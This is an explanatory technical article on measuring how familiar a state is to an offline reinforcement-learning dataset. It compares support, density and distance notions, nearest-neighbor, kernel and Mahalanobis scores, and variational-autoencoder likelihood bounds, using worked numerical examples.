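# Measuring state familiarity with density estimates and dataset distances in reinforcement learning

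## What it means for a state to be familiar

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns to choose actions in sequence so as to collect as much reward as possible. Such a task is usually modeled as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward rule, and a probability for each next state that depends only on the current state and action. A discount factor below 1 makes later rewards count for less. The agent's policy assigns a probability to each action in every state. In the lunar-lander simulation, a common small test task, a state is a list of eight numbers (position, velocity, tilt, rate of turn, and whether each leg touches the ground), and the agent can fire one of three engines or none.

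Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy using only a fixed set of recorded transitions, called an offline dataset, whereas most reinforcement learning lets the agent try actions and observe the results. Each transition consists of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The policy that generated the data is called the behavior policy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this policy is usually not known exactly and may be a mixture of several policies.

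Once deployed, the trained agent may encounter states that the dataset does not cover. A familiarity score is any number meant to measure how well the dataset covers a given state.

### Why offline training leaves unseen states open

Many offline methods learn a value function Q(s, a), an estimate of the discounted reward that follows if the agent takes action a in state s. One training step, the Bellman update, picks a stored transition (s, a, r, s′) and moves Q(s, a) toward r + γQ(s′, a′), where γ is the discount factor and a′ is the action the current policy would choose in s′. Another step changes the policy to choose actions with high Q in the stored states. Both steps use only stored states, so two policies that agree on all of them do equally well in training, even if they disagree everywhere else.

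A neural network outputs an action even in a state that was not in its training data, as a by-product of fitting the states that were. Close to the data, that action may be good because networks generalize, but no term in the training objective checks it. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression*, call the resulting behavior uncontrolled and add that it can take the agent further from the data with every step. Policies trained only to imitate have the same weakness. Chen, Ganguly and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Generative Models for Offline Policy Learning*, point out that such a policy has no way to return to the demonstrated region, so small deviations add up.

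Longer training on the same records would not supply the missing information about unrecorded states. Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that many environments (MDPs) agree with the recorded transitions but differ beyond them. The best action in an unrecorded state may depend on which of those MDPs is the real one, and the agent could find that out only by visiting the state.

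A policy could avoid unfamiliar states by staying where the data is, but it can hardly do so while improving on the behavior policy. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) goes further, claiming that an improved policy necessarily visits a different distribution of states. This is slightly too strong, because in a task where actions don't affect the next state, a policy can improve without changing which states it visits. The claim does seem to hold for flying or walking. However, a different distribution need not contain new states, and an agent that meets recorded states in new proportions has a much milder problem than one that meets states absent from the data.

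Mao and colleagues list three origins of these out-of-distribution (OOD) states:

- The learned policy takes an action that the behavior policy would not have taken, and the action leads somewhere new.
- The environment is random. An episode may begin in a state that the dataset lacks, or an ordinary action in an ordinary state may have an unusual result.
- Something outside the model pushes the agent, such as wind or a person getting in the way.

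Limits on the agent's actions help only with unfamiliar states that those actions cause. A lander that copies the behavior policy perfectly can still start an episode at an unusual tilt or run into a gust.

### Support, density and distance

OOD is harder to define when the environment is random. If the behavior policy could have taken the action and the environment could have produced the unusual result, then the new state is missing from the dataset only by chance. It is OOD relative to the recorded data, but not relative to the process that generated the data.

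The support is the set of states to which the data-generating process gives positive probability (for continuous states, positive density), so a state is either in it or not. Mao and colleagues, whose method SCAS steers agents back toward valuable recorded states, use this criterion. They say the out-of-distribution (OOD) state problem exists when, in the test environment, the policy reaches a state whose density in the dataset is zero. Density is a matter of degree, since it is the probability per unit of volume near a state. *Variational OOD State Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Jiang and Tan, 2025), which introduces the method DASP, defines OOD states as those that the behavior policy visits with low frequency, so here low density is enough. Distance to the nearest stored state requires no probability model, but it does require choosing how to measure the difference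 between two states.

Papers often switch between these notions, but the three can disagree about the same state. Suppose states are points on a line and a dataset holds 10,000 of them, half spread evenly between 0 and 1 and half spread evenly between 10 and 1,010. The state 500 lies in the support. Its density is 0.0005, a thousandth of the density at 0.5, and the nearest stored state is on average about 0.1 away. The state 1.01 lies outside the support and has density zero, yet a stored state sits about 0.01 away. A support test accepts 500 and rejects 1.01. A density threshold of 0.001 rejects both. A distance threshold of 0.05 accepts 1.01 and, more often than not, rejects 500. None of these tests is right in every environment. A policy that works at 1.00 will probably work at 1.01 if the environment changes smoothly, but it may not if there is a wall at 1.

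A finite sample cannot settle whether a state has zero density. If zero density means that the state is absent from the dataset, almost every state in a continuous space qualifies, because a new state practically never matches a stored one exactly. Even the next state from the behavior policy would then count as OOD. If it means zero density under the process that generated the data, nobody can observe it, because a dataset can also miss states that are merely rare. A state that turns up on average once in 10,000 independent draws is absent from a dataset of 10,000 draws with probability (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37%. For a state that turns up once in a million draws, the probability is about 99%.

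Wu and Yang (2015) show in *Chebyshev polynomials, moment matching, and optimal estimation of the unseen* that, without further assumptions, no method can estimate the number of points in the support of a discrete distribution to a given accuracy, because the sample may have missed any number of rare points. If every possible point has probability at least 1/k, on the order of k/log k samples are enough, but no such k is available for a robot's joint angles and velocities.

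*Testing Support Size More Efficiently Than Learning Histograms* (2024) avoids this problem by treating the effective support size as the more natural target. This is the smallest number of elements that together hold 1 − ε of the probability, for some small ε, so it excludes the far tail. Offline reinforcement learning has made a similar move from "zero density" to "low density" but kept the word "support", which in this literature often means density above a chosen threshold. Ni and colleagues define the behavioral support of a state as the set of actions whose frequency in the dataset exceeds a small ε, and Chen and colleagues write the "support constraint" of the algorithm BEAR with a similar cutoff.

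Density can at least be estimated from data, but a rare state is not always a dangerous one. Touchdown takes up only a few of the hundreds of steps in a lunar landing, so touchdown states are scarce in the data even though every successful flight passes through them.

A dataset of trajectories can be a poor guide to how much of the process it has missed. The missing mass is the probability that a fresh draw will be a state never seen before, and the classical Good–Turing estimate of it is the number of states seen exactly once divided by the sample size. This estimate works for independent draws, but Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj (2024) show in *Just Wing It* that it can fail badly when each state resembles the one before, as in reinforcement learning trajectories. In their example, a process stays where it is with probability 1 − p and otherwise jumps to a random state out of a very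 large set. Because the process tends to stay in place, hardly any state appears exactly once. With p = 0.1, the Good–Turing estimate averages at most 10%, while the true missing mass averages at least 75%. Their remedy leaves out a window of neighboring steps around each state before checking whether it occurs elsewhere. The result concerns a single trajectory through discrete states, and a dataset of many separate episodes should suffer less. Still, 10,000 consecutive steps cover less of the state space than 10,000 independent draws, so the record count alone will overstate familiarity.

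### States, actions and pairs

A dataset contains states with actions attached, and a density can refer to either or to both. The link between them is

d(s, a) = d(s) · β(a|s),

where d(s) is the density of the state in the data, β(a|s) is the probability that the behavior policy takes action a once it is in s, and d(s, a) is the joint density of the pair.

A dataset of 10,000 steps might contain one state s only once and another state 1,000 times. If the behavior policy always takes the same action a in s, then β(a|s) = 1, the highest possible value, but the state frequency d(s) and the frequency of the state-action pair are both 0.0001. If the dataset records ten different actions 100 times each in the other state, that state has frequency 0.1, each action has conditional probability 0.1, and each state-action pair has frequency 0.01. The action recorded once is therefore ten times better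 supported than any of the actions recorded 100 times when support is measured by conditional action probability, but a hundred times worse supported when it is measured by joint frequency.

If a state appears only once in the data, the estimate of β(a|s) for the recorded action is 1, whatever the behavior policy would have done on a second visit. A neural network that estimates β has a similar problem because its action probabilities sum to one in every state, so it returns a normal-looking distribution even for states that are not in the data. A constraint on action density therefore keeps the agent close to what the behavior policy did in a state, but does not measure whether the state is familiar.

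The confusion has practical consequences. *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) examines algorithms that use action probability alone to decide which values to trust, including BEAR and a tabular algorithm called BCQL. They use value estimates from states that the data barely cover, where one or two lucky rewards can make an action look excellent. The paper tests this on two MDPs with a handful of states, counting how often each algorithm finds the optimal policy in 100 runs. In one MDP, the older algorithms got worse as the dataset grew, because rare events began to appear in it, and recovered only with very large samples.

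Liu and colleagues instead keep a pair only if its estimated joint density reaches a threshold b, and give all other pairs a value of zero, the most pessimistic value possible in their setting. In the small MDPs, they set b to 10 divided by the sample size, which requires about ten records of each pair. With 10,000 steps, b is 0.001, so the pair recorded once has only a tenth of the required density.

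Joint density does not isolate the state either. If an action occurs once in a state that appears 1,000 times, the pair has frequency 0.0001, the same as the pair in the rare state. Joint density can therefore give the same value to an unusual action in a familiar state and a routine action in an unfamiliar one. To measure familiarity with the state alone, one has to sum the joint density over all actions, which gives d(s).

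### From a score to a decision

The requirements for a familiarity score depend on its use. In training, it can serve as a penalty. Chen and colleagues describe methods that replace the estimated reward r with r − λu, where u measures uncertainty about the state and action and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The scale of u matters here because λu is subtracted directly from the reward. A score can also guide correction, as when Jiang and colleagues encourage the policy to choose actions whose outcomes have higher density. This use requires a score that rises as the agent moves back toward the data, since a score that is equally bad everywhere outside the data gives the agent no direction. In operation, a score can serve as an alarm. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), who present a benchmark of detectors for running agents in *OOD-RL-Bench*, envision an agent that detects unfamiliar conditions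 and then defers, intervenes or reverts to a safe controller. For an alarm, the score mainly needs to rank unfamiliar states above familiar ones and have a sensible threshold.

The standard measure of order is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar case gets a more anomalous score than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If four familiar states have anomaly scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and two unfamiliar ones have 3.5 and 5, seven of the eight pairs are in the right order, and the AUROC is 0.875. Only the order counts, so a density and its logarithm have the same AUROC. The result also depends on which unfamiliar cases the tester picked, and almost any score will get a high AUROC if they are wildly abnormal.

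AUROC doesn't determine where to set the threshold. The usual method, which Mittag and colleagues use for most of their detectors, is to set it at a high percentile of the scores from clean runs. At the 99th percentile, about 1% of familiar states trigger a false alarm, so 1,000 familiar steps produce about 10 false alarms on average. Correlation between neighboring steps makes the alarms cluster but doesn't change this average. If the steps were independent, only about one in 23,000 runs of that length would have no false alarms.

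False alarms can outnumber real ones when unfamiliar states are rare. Suppose a detector catches 90% of unfamiliar states and has a 1% false-alarm rate. If 10 of 1,000 steps are unfamiliar, the detector catches 9 of them on average, while the other 990 steps produce an average of 9.9 false alarms, so more than half of all alarms are false.

A higher threshold reduces false alarms, but it lengthens the detection delay (the number of steps between the onset of a fault and the first alarm) and is hard to set. To average one false alarm in ten runs of 1,000 steps, the rate per step has to fall to 0.01%. Mittag and colleagues fit their detectors on thirty clean episodes of at most 500 steps, which gives no more than 15,000 states. Only one or two of those states would score above the 99.99th percentile, so the threshold would depend on them.

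## Distances and kernel densities computed from stored states

The simplest familiarity scores need no neural network. They compare the state being scored, called the query, directly with the states in the offline dataset. To see how these scores differ, suppose that each state is a single number and the dataset holds six states: 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 2.0. The agent then meets three new states: 0.5, just past the end of the cluster; 1.2, in the middle of the gap; and 2.1, next to the isolated state at 2.0.

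### Nearest-neighbor distances

The nearest-neighbor distance r₁ is the distance from the query to the closest stored state, and r_k is the distance to the k-th closest. For states with several coordinates, the distance is usually Euclidean, the square root of the summed squared differences, which treats one unit as equally important in every coordinate. Nearest-neighbor distances assume nothing about the shape of the data, so they also work when the stored states form several clusters.

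Queries 0.5 and 2.1 both lie 0.1 from a stored state, so r₁ ranks them as equally familiar and much more familiar than 1.2, which lies 0.8 from its nearest stored state. The second-nearest distances are 0.2 for 0.5, 0.8 for 1.2 and 1.7 for 2.1. Query 2.1 therefore ranks as less familiar than 1.2 when k = 2, even though 2.1 is next to a stored state and 1.2 is in the middle of an empty gap. This happens because 1.2 has a stored state 0.8 away on each side, while the second-nearest stored state to 2.1 is at 0.4.

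A distance can also be turned into a density. Dasgupta and Kpotufe (2014), in *Optimal rates for k-NN density and mode estimation*, use the estimate

f_k(x) = k / (n · V_d · r_k^d),

where n is the number of stored states, d the number of coordinates and V_d the volume of a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions (2 on a line, π in a plane). The ball of radius r_k around the query holds a fraction k/n of the data, and dividing by its volume gives the density. This is accurate if the density is roughly constant inside the ball. With k = 2, query 0.5 gets 2/(6 · 2 · 0.2) ≈ 0.83, query 1.2 gets 0.21 and query 2.1 gets 0.10. For a fixed k, a larger r_k always means a lower f_k, so the two scores have the same AUROC. The conversion matters only if the number itself enters a calculation, such as a reward penalty.

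*Analysis of KNN Density Estimation* (Zhao and Lai, 2020) replaces the k in this formula with k − 1. The probability P inside the ball varies from sample to sample, and the average of 1/P is n/(k − 1), so the k − 1 version is correct on average wherever the density is constant. The change multiplies every estimate by the same factor, so it does not change the ranking.

The estimate is noisy when k is small, with a relative random error of about 1/√k, or 10% at k = 100. Increasing k reduces the noise but widens the ball until it mixes regions of different density. At k = 6, every ball in the example extends to the farthest record. The estimates become 0.33 at 0.5, 0.42 at 1.2 and 0.24 at 2.1, so the point in the empty gap, 1.2, now looks the most familiar of the three.

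Far from the data, f_k falls so slowly that its integral over all space is infinite, so it isn't a proper probability density. Zhao and Lai fix this by capping the radius: if r_k exceeds a limit a, they count the stored states within distance a instead. This improves the density estimate but makes it less useful for steering an agent back toward the data, because the capped estimate is exactly zero, and so gives no direction, wherever no stored state lies within distance a.

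### Kernel density estimates

A kernel density estimate places a small bump on every stored state and averages the bumps. With Gaussian bumps the formula is

p_h(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ (2πh²)^(−d/2) · exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2h²),

where the bandwidth h is the standard deviation of each bump. The method assumes that one width suits every region and every direction, but like the nearest-neighbor distance it can follow any number of clusters.

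At h = 0.2, each kernel in the six-state example peaks at 1/(6 · 0.2 · √(2π)) ≈ 0.33. Query 2.1 is half a bandwidth from the record at 2.0, so its density is 88% of that peak, or 0.29, and the other five records add a negligible amount. Query 0.5 gets the same 0.29 from the record at 0.4, plus smaller amounts from 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, for a total of 0.66. Query 1.2, in the gap between 0.4 and 2.0, has a density of about 0.0002. The kernel estimate therefore distinguishes 0.5 from 2.1, which r₁ cannot do, and still assigns both a much higher density than 1.2.

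| Score | Query 0.5 | Query 1.2 | Query 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest distance r₁ | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Second-nearest distance r₂ | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| Kernel density, h = 0.05 | 0.18 | 7 × 10⁻⁵⁶ | 0.18 |
| Kernel density, h = 0.2 | 0.66 | 0.0002 | 0.29 |
| Kernel density, h = 1 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0 | 0.94 | 2.14 |

That result depends on h. At h = 0.05 only the closest record contributes much, and the kernel estimate ranks the queries almost exactly as r₁ does. At h = 1 the kernels overlap so much that the estimate in the gap is higher than the estimate at 2.1. The order of those two switches just below h = 0.5. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) describes the general trade-off, in which a small bandwidth makes the estimate sensitive to random variation in the sample (high variance) and a large one smooths away real structure (high bias).

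The oldest rule for choosing h can work badly here. Sheather (2004) describes this "rule of thumb", which picks the best bandwidth for normally distributed data. In one dimension it gives h = 1.06 · σ · n^(−1/5), where σ is the standard deviation. The lone record at 2.0 accounts for 80% of the variance in the example and raises σ to 0.75. The rule then gives h ≈ 0.55, which is wide enough that the gap ranks above 2.1. A common variant measures spread by the interquartile range, which ignores the extremes, and gives about 0.12. Both rules are designed to estimate the density accurately. For familiarity, the relevant width is the distance over which the policy's action stays good, which can't be determined from the stored states alone.

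The choice of h or k also affects where a correction method would send the agent. From 1.3, r₁ decreases toward the lone record at 2.0, and the kernel density at h = 0.2 increases in the same direction. At h = 1, the density increases toward the cluster instead. The second-nearest distance is a worse guide than either, because it decreases as the agent moves from 1.3 to 1.2 and then starts to increase. An agent that moves only to reduce this distance therefore stops in the middle of the gap.

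Kernel density estimates are least reliable at the edge of the data, where a familiarity threshold has to separate familiar states from unfamiliar ones. If states fill a region evenly up to its edge, half of the neighborhood of an edge state is empty, so the estimate there is about half the true density. *A Tutorial on Kernel Density Estimation and Recent Advances* (2017) reports that this boundary bias is proportional to the bandwidth h, whereas the ordinary bias is proportional to h² and so vanishes faster as h shrinks. Corrections exist for known boundaries, but the boundary of an offline dataset is unknown. Zhao and Lai prove that in this case no density estimator can reduce its largest error to zero, however many samples it has.

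Gaussian kernels also fall off very quickly with distance. Mittag and colleagues compute their anomaly score as −log(p + ε), where the small constant ε avoids taking the logarithm of zero. If ε were 10⁻¹⁰, the score in the six-state example would level off about 1.3 past the last record, so moderate and extreme departures beyond that point would score almost the same. This is acceptable for an alarm, but a correction method needs the logarithm of the density itself, which keeps falling with the square of the distance.

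### Mahalanobis distance

Mahalanobis distance replaces the stored states with a summary of them, the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. The squared distance is

D²(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

In one dimension, D is the number of standard deviations between the query and the mean. In several dimensions, D gives less weight to differences in directions where the data vary a lot, so unlike Euclidean distance, it doesn't change when a coordinate's unit changes from meters to centimeters. If the data vary little or not at all in some direction, Σ⁻¹ becomes huge or does not exist. Mittag and colleagues add a small multiple λ of the identity matrix to Σ to prevent this.

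The method assumes that the states form a single, roughly elliptical cloud, but these six do not. The state at 2.0 pulls their mean from 0.2 to 0.5 and raises their standard deviation from 0.16 to 0.75. Query 0.5 falls on the mean, so its distance is 0, lower than that of any stored state. Query 1.2 has a distance of 0.94, which would be unremarkable in a normal distribution, although no stored state is closer to it than 0.8. With two equal clusters, the mean would lie between them, so the emptiest region would score as the most familiar.

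One remedy is to fit a separate mean and covariance to each cluster. Image classifiers can use their class labels as clusters, but states have no labels, so the designer has to choose the number of clusters. A cluster with only one state also has no variance, so the constant λ, which was meant as a numerical safeguard, sets the scale of the score. If 2.0 forms its own cluster, the squared distance from it to 2.1 is 0.01/λ, which is 1 for λ = 0.01 and 100 for λ = 0.0001.

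Mahalanobis distance can also make routine states look like extreme outliers when a coordinate takes only two values, as the lunar lander's leg-contact flags do. If a leg touches the ground in 2% of recorded steps, the flag's standard deviation is 0.14, so a routine touchdown lies seven standard deviations from the mean. Its D² is at least 49, while the average D² over the whole dataset is eight, the number of coordinates. In Mittag and colleagues' lunar-lander tests, Mahalanobis distance ranked faults less accurately on average than a kernel density, although that average covers many kinds of fault.

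### When a lone record should count

Whether a single record at 2.0 makes 2.1 familiar depends on the use. Barring a sensor error, the record proves that the system can reach 2.0, and it shows the result of one action there. An alarm meant to catch states unlike any the system has encountered could reasonably treat 2.1 as familiar. A method that estimates how good an action is needs more records, such as the about ten per state-action pair that Liu and colleagues require.

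The threshold on a kernel estimate controls how many nearby records a state needs to be accepted, as k does in a nearest-neighbor score. At h = 0.2 one record contributes at most 0.33, so a threshold above 0.33 rejects any state with only one record nearby, while a lower threshold can accept it. This maximum shrinks as the dataset grows. If the cluster held 5,999 states instead of five, the density around 2.0 would peak at only 0.00033, and a threshold of 0.1 that used to accept 2.1 would now reject it, even though the data near 2.0 is unchanged and r₁ is still 0.1. A density measures what share of the data lies nearby, whereas r_k measures the distance to the k-th nearest record, so r_k is probably the better guide for a rare but well-recorded maneuver.

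Neighbor counts are harder to interpret when the stored states come from trajectories. Successive states resemble each other, so a stored state with no close neighbors suggests a sudden jump or a faulty reading. It is easier to overcount visits, because ten close neighbors may be ten consecutive steps of one episode, which amount to a single visit. Counting at most one neighbor per episode would make k the number of separate visits.

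To set the threshold from the stored states, the designer has to leave each state out when computing its own score, because its distance to itself is zero. In the example, 2.0 then has a nearest distance of 1.6, and the other five states have 0.1. A threshold that accepts all six must be at least 1.6, which also accepts the gap. A threshold of 0.15 rejects the gap and accepts 2.1, but during calibration it rejects the recorded state 2.0.

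### The cost of a query

Nearest-neighbor and kernel scores require storing the whole dataset, and the simplest way to compute them is to measure the distance from the query to every stored state. With a million states of 17 numbers each, every query requires 17 million coordinate differences, which takes an ordinary processor around ten milliseconds. Mahalanobis distance requires storing only the mean and a 17-by-17 matrix, and each query takes about 300 multiplications, regardless of how many states were used in the fit.

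Search trees can reduce the work by skipping regions too far away to matter. Zhao and Lai (2023), in *Minimax Optimal Q Learning with Nearest Neighbors*, estimate values by averaging over similar recorded states. They suggest using a separate k-d tree, which splits space one coordinate at a time, for each action. Such trees work well in a few dimensions. In many dimensions, according to *What is the nearest neighbor in high dimensional spaces?*, a single query searches almost the entire index, and a plain scan is faster. Approximate search is another option. It suits familiarity scores better than retrieval because returning a slightly more distant neighbor gives the wrong record but nearly the right distance.

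### How much data a density needs

The expected squared error of a kernel estimate is its squared bias plus its variance. For a density with two bounded derivatives, the squared bias is proportional to h⁴. The variance is proportional to 1/(n·h^d), because the number of states in a neighborhood of width h is proportional to n·h^d. The two terms balance when h is proportional to n^(−1/(4+d)), and the squared error then shrinks in proportion to n^(−4/(4+d)).

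The amount of data required grows exponentially with the number of coordinates, d. To halve the typical error (the root of the squared error), the dataset has to grow by a factor of 2^((4+d)/2), which is about 6 in one dimension, 64 in eight and 1,400 in 17. The course notes *The curse of dimensionality* start from 100 samples in one dimension, ignore constant factors, and find that three dimensions require about six times as many for the same error bound. The same formula gives about 63,000 samples for the lunar lander's eight coordinates and 250 million for a state of 17 numbers, the size used in some walking-robot simulations.

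Dasgupta and Kpotufe obtain the same rate for nearest-neighbor densities, with k proportional to n^(4/(4+d)), and show that it is the best possible under these smoothness assumptions. *Model selection of stochastic simulation algorithm based on generalized divergence measures* (2014) attributes to Loftsgaarden and Quesenberry an older suggestion of k = √n, which matches this scaling only at d = 4. Kernel and nearest-neighbor estimates can still differ where data are sparse, because the nearest-neighbor ball widens there and a fixed bandwidth does not. In Zhao and Lai's simulations, the capped nearest-neighbor estimate did slightly worse than a kernel estimate on a Cauchy distribution, which has heavy tails, and clearly better on a distribution with even heavier tails.

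These rates describe the error in the density's numerical value, but an alarm can work with a rough estimate. The kernel densities of 2.1 and 1.2 differ by a factor of more than 1,000, so even a 50% error in both would leave their order unchanged. The rates matter more when a penalty uses the value directly or when a state is close to the threshold.

### Distance concentration

In many dimensions, distances between random points become nearly equal. For two independent points whose d coordinates are all standard Gaussian, each coordinate difference has variance 2, so its square has mean 2 and variance 8. The squared distance is the sum of d such squares, so it has mean 2d and standard deviation √(8d). Its relative spread is √(8d)/(2d) = √(2/d), which is 1.0 at d = 2 and 0.1 at d = 200. At d = 200, nearly all distances lie within a few units of 20.

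Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999), in *When Is "Nearest Neighbor" Meaningful?*, prove more generally that if the relative variance of the distance (or of some fixed power of it) goes to zero as dimensions are added, then for a fixed number of data points the ratio of the farthest distance to the nearest goes to 1. The Gaussian example meets this condition, since its relative variance is 2/d. The theorem also covers a case in which every coordinate depends on the one before it, so the coordinates need not be independent.

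The ratio of the farthest distance to the nearest falls sharply within the first 20 dimensions. Beyer and colleagues drew a million points uniformly from a cube and averaged over 1,000 queries. In one dimension, the farthest point was about ten million times as far away as the nearest. This ratio had fallen by six orders of magnitude at ten dimensions, and it was only 4 at 20 dimensions. A dataset with correlated coordinates behaved almost identically. More data helps only a little. *Lower Bounds on Performance of Metric Tree Indexing Schemes* (2008) reports that with 10,000 random points in a 50-dimensional cube, the typical nearest distance is 1.97 and the average distance between two points is 2.87.

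When distances are this close together, a small amount of noise is likely to change which point is nearest, as *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) notes. The paper also notes that a few "hubs" become the nearest neighbors of many points without being close to them in any useful sense. This is a serious problem for a method that copies the action stored with the nearest state.

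The theorem is less of a problem for a familiarity score than it seems, because it concerns the distances from one query to different stored states, whereas a familiarity score compares different queries. An unfamiliar query can be about equally far from all stored states and still be farther from them than a familiar query would be. At d = 200, the squared distance between familiar states is about 400, give or take 40. A fault that doubles the spread of every coordinate in the query raises the average to 1,000, which is easy to detect. A fault that shifts a single coordinate by five standard deviations raises it only to 425, which is within the ordinary variation. At d = 2, the same shift raises the average from 4 to 29, with an ordinary spread of 4. High dimension therefore hides faults in a few coordinates much more than faults in all of them.

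Other work warns against overinterpreting distance concentration. *The Curse Revisited* (2021) separates data into true signal and noise and concludes that neighbors can remain correct even when noise dominates the distances. *Breaking the curse of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel* (2021) points out that nearest-neighbor classifiers still reach reasonable accuracy in high dimensions, which they could not do if distances carried no information.

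### Data near a low-dimensional surface

Recorded states rarely fill the space their coordinates span. A walking robot's joints move together, so its states during a steady gait lie near a closed curve. Variations in speed or slope widen this curve into a surface with a few dimensions. The intrinsic dimension of the data is the number of dimensions of that surface.

Beyer and colleagues tested this case by generating points on a two-dimensional plane and representing them with up to 100 coordinates. However many coordinates they used, the contrast between the nearest and farthest distances stayed about the same as in one or two dimensions, because adding coordinates that are combinations of the same two numbers stretches all distances without making them more alike.

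Kim, Shin and colleagues (2018) prove a corresponding result for kernel estimates in *Uniform Convergence of the Kernel Density Estimator Adaptive to Intrinsic Volume Dimension*. They define a "volume dimension" v by how fast the probability inside a small ball falls as its radius r shrinks. For an evenly covered surface, this probability is proportional to r^v, where v is the dimension of the surface. The number of stored states within a bandwidth is proportional to n·h^v rather than n·h^d, and the relative random error near the surface is about 1/√(n·h^v), apart from a logarithmic factor. For a two-dimensional surface, the formula that gave a required sample size of 250 million in 17 dimensions gives about 250. A designer who doesn't know v can still use the usual formula, because a wrong power of h in front multiplies every density by the same constant and leaves the ranking unchanged.

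The result of Kim and colleagues concerns the difference between the kernel estimate and its average over possible datasets. That average is a smoothed version of the distribution, and it exists even if the distribution has no density. For instance, if every episode starts from the same state, that state has positive probability and its density is infinite, but the smoothed version has a finite peak there. For judging familiarity at a scale of h, the smoothed version is arguably the better quantity to estimate.

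More coordinates can even help when a few hidden factors drive all of them. *Factor-Assisted Density Estimation* (2026) derives an error bound whose main terms depend only on the number of factors. The remaining terms come from estimating the factors and shrink as the number of measurements per observation and the sample size both grow.

Real data lie near a surface rather than exactly on it. At scales smaller than the sensor noise, they spread in every direction, so using a bandwidth smaller than the noise leads to the full-dimensional problem again. A low intrinsic dimension also doesn't guarantee useful distances. In a counterexample from Beyer and colleagues, the corners of a high-dimensional cube have dimension zero because they are separate points, but random corners are almost equally far apart. States made up of many on-off flags would resemble this case.

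An unfamiliar state can lie off the surface in any of the remaining directions, and its nearest-neighbor distance shows this once the state is farther from the surface than the usual spacing of the data. If 10,000 states are spread over a flat square with sides of length 1, a new state on the square is typically about 0.005 from its nearest neighbor, and moving it 0.05 off the square makes that distance roughly ten times as large. If 10,000 states filled a 17-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, the typical nearest-neighbor distance would be more than 0.6, and a move of 0.05 would be too small to notice.

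## What autoencoders, normalizing flows and diffusion models compute

Nearest-neighbor and kernel methods need the stored states to score each query. A deep generative model, a neural network that can produce new data resembling its training data, replaces the stored states with a fixed set of weights. Researchers in offline policy learning mostly use these models for other purposes. Chen and colleagues describe diffusion models that serve as policies, planners and sources of synthetic data. Many generative models can also assign a number to a state. Depending on the model, this number is the state's exact log-likelihood under the model, a lower bound on it, or an error that is not a density.

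### Variational autoencoders

A variational autoencoder (VAE) describes the data as the result of two random steps. The first draws a code z, a short list of numbers, from a fixed distribution p(z), usually a standard Gaussian. The second draws a state x from a distribution p(x|z) that a network called the decoder computes from z. The likelihood of a state is an average over all codes,

p(x) = ∫ p(z) p(x|z) dz.

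This integral has no closed form when the decoder is a neural network. Estimating it by averaging over random codes from p(z) works badly because hardly any of them decode to something close to x.

Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, add a second network, the encoder. It takes x and outputs the mean and standard deviation of a Gaussian q(z|x) over the codes that could have produced x. Training adjusts both networks to maximize the evidence lower bound (ELBO),

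ELBO(x) = E_q[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

The first term of the ELBO measures how well the decoder reconstructs x from the encoder's codes. If the decoder outputs a Gaussian with a fixed standard deviation s, this term is the squared reconstruction error times −1/(2s²), plus a constant. The second term is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another and is zero only if they are equal. A code coordinate with mean m and standard deviation σ contributes ½(m² + σ² − 1 − log σ²) to the divergence. This is zero when m = 0 and σ = 1. A coordinate with m = 3 and σ = 0.5 lowers the ELBO by 4.8.

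To score a state, the program runs the encoder, adds scaled noise to the mean to get a code, runs the decoder on that code and combines the two terms.

### The gap between the bound and the likelihood

Kingma and Welling show that the ELBO falls short of log p(x) by exactly KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x)), where p(z|x) is the model's true distribution of codes given x. This gap varies between states, so ranking them by ELBO can give a different order from ranking them by log p(x).

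Suppose state A has a log-likelihood of −5 and a gap of 4, and state B has a log-likelihood of −8 and a gap of 0.5. The model's density at A is about 20 (e³) times its density at B. But the ELBO is −9 for A and −8.5 for B, so it ranks B as more familiar, and a threshold of −8.75 accepts B and rejects A.

Even a reasonably good encoder can produce gaps this large. If it gets the spread of the codes right but misses their mean by δ standard deviations, the gap is δ²/2 per code coordinate. With 16 coordinates, a miss of 0.7 standard deviations in each gives a total gap of about 4, and a miss of 0.25 gives 0.5.

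*A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) divides the gap into two parts. The approximation gap remains even with the best Gaussian for a given x, because the true distribution of codes is not Gaussian. The amortization gap arises because a single network outputs the Gaussian for every x and doesn't always find the best one. *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) measured both gaps on images. The two were nearly equal on handwritten digits, but the amortization gap was larger on pictures of clothing and much larger on small color photographs. A larger encoder reduced the total, mainly by reducing the amortization gap.

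Those measurements are averages over many images, but the ranking depends on how the gap varies from state to state. The encoder is probably less accurate on states it has rarely or never seen, so the gap likely lowers the scores of both rare and unfamiliar states. This helps an alarm catch unfamiliar states, but it also makes a rare recorded maneuver look less familiar than it is under the model's own likelihood.

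A larger encoder is more flexible, and *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) argues that a very flexible encoder makes the model overfit its training set. The gap would then be smaller on stored states than on new states from the same process, so a threshold computed from the stored states would reject too many of the new ones. Setting the threshold on held-out states is safer.

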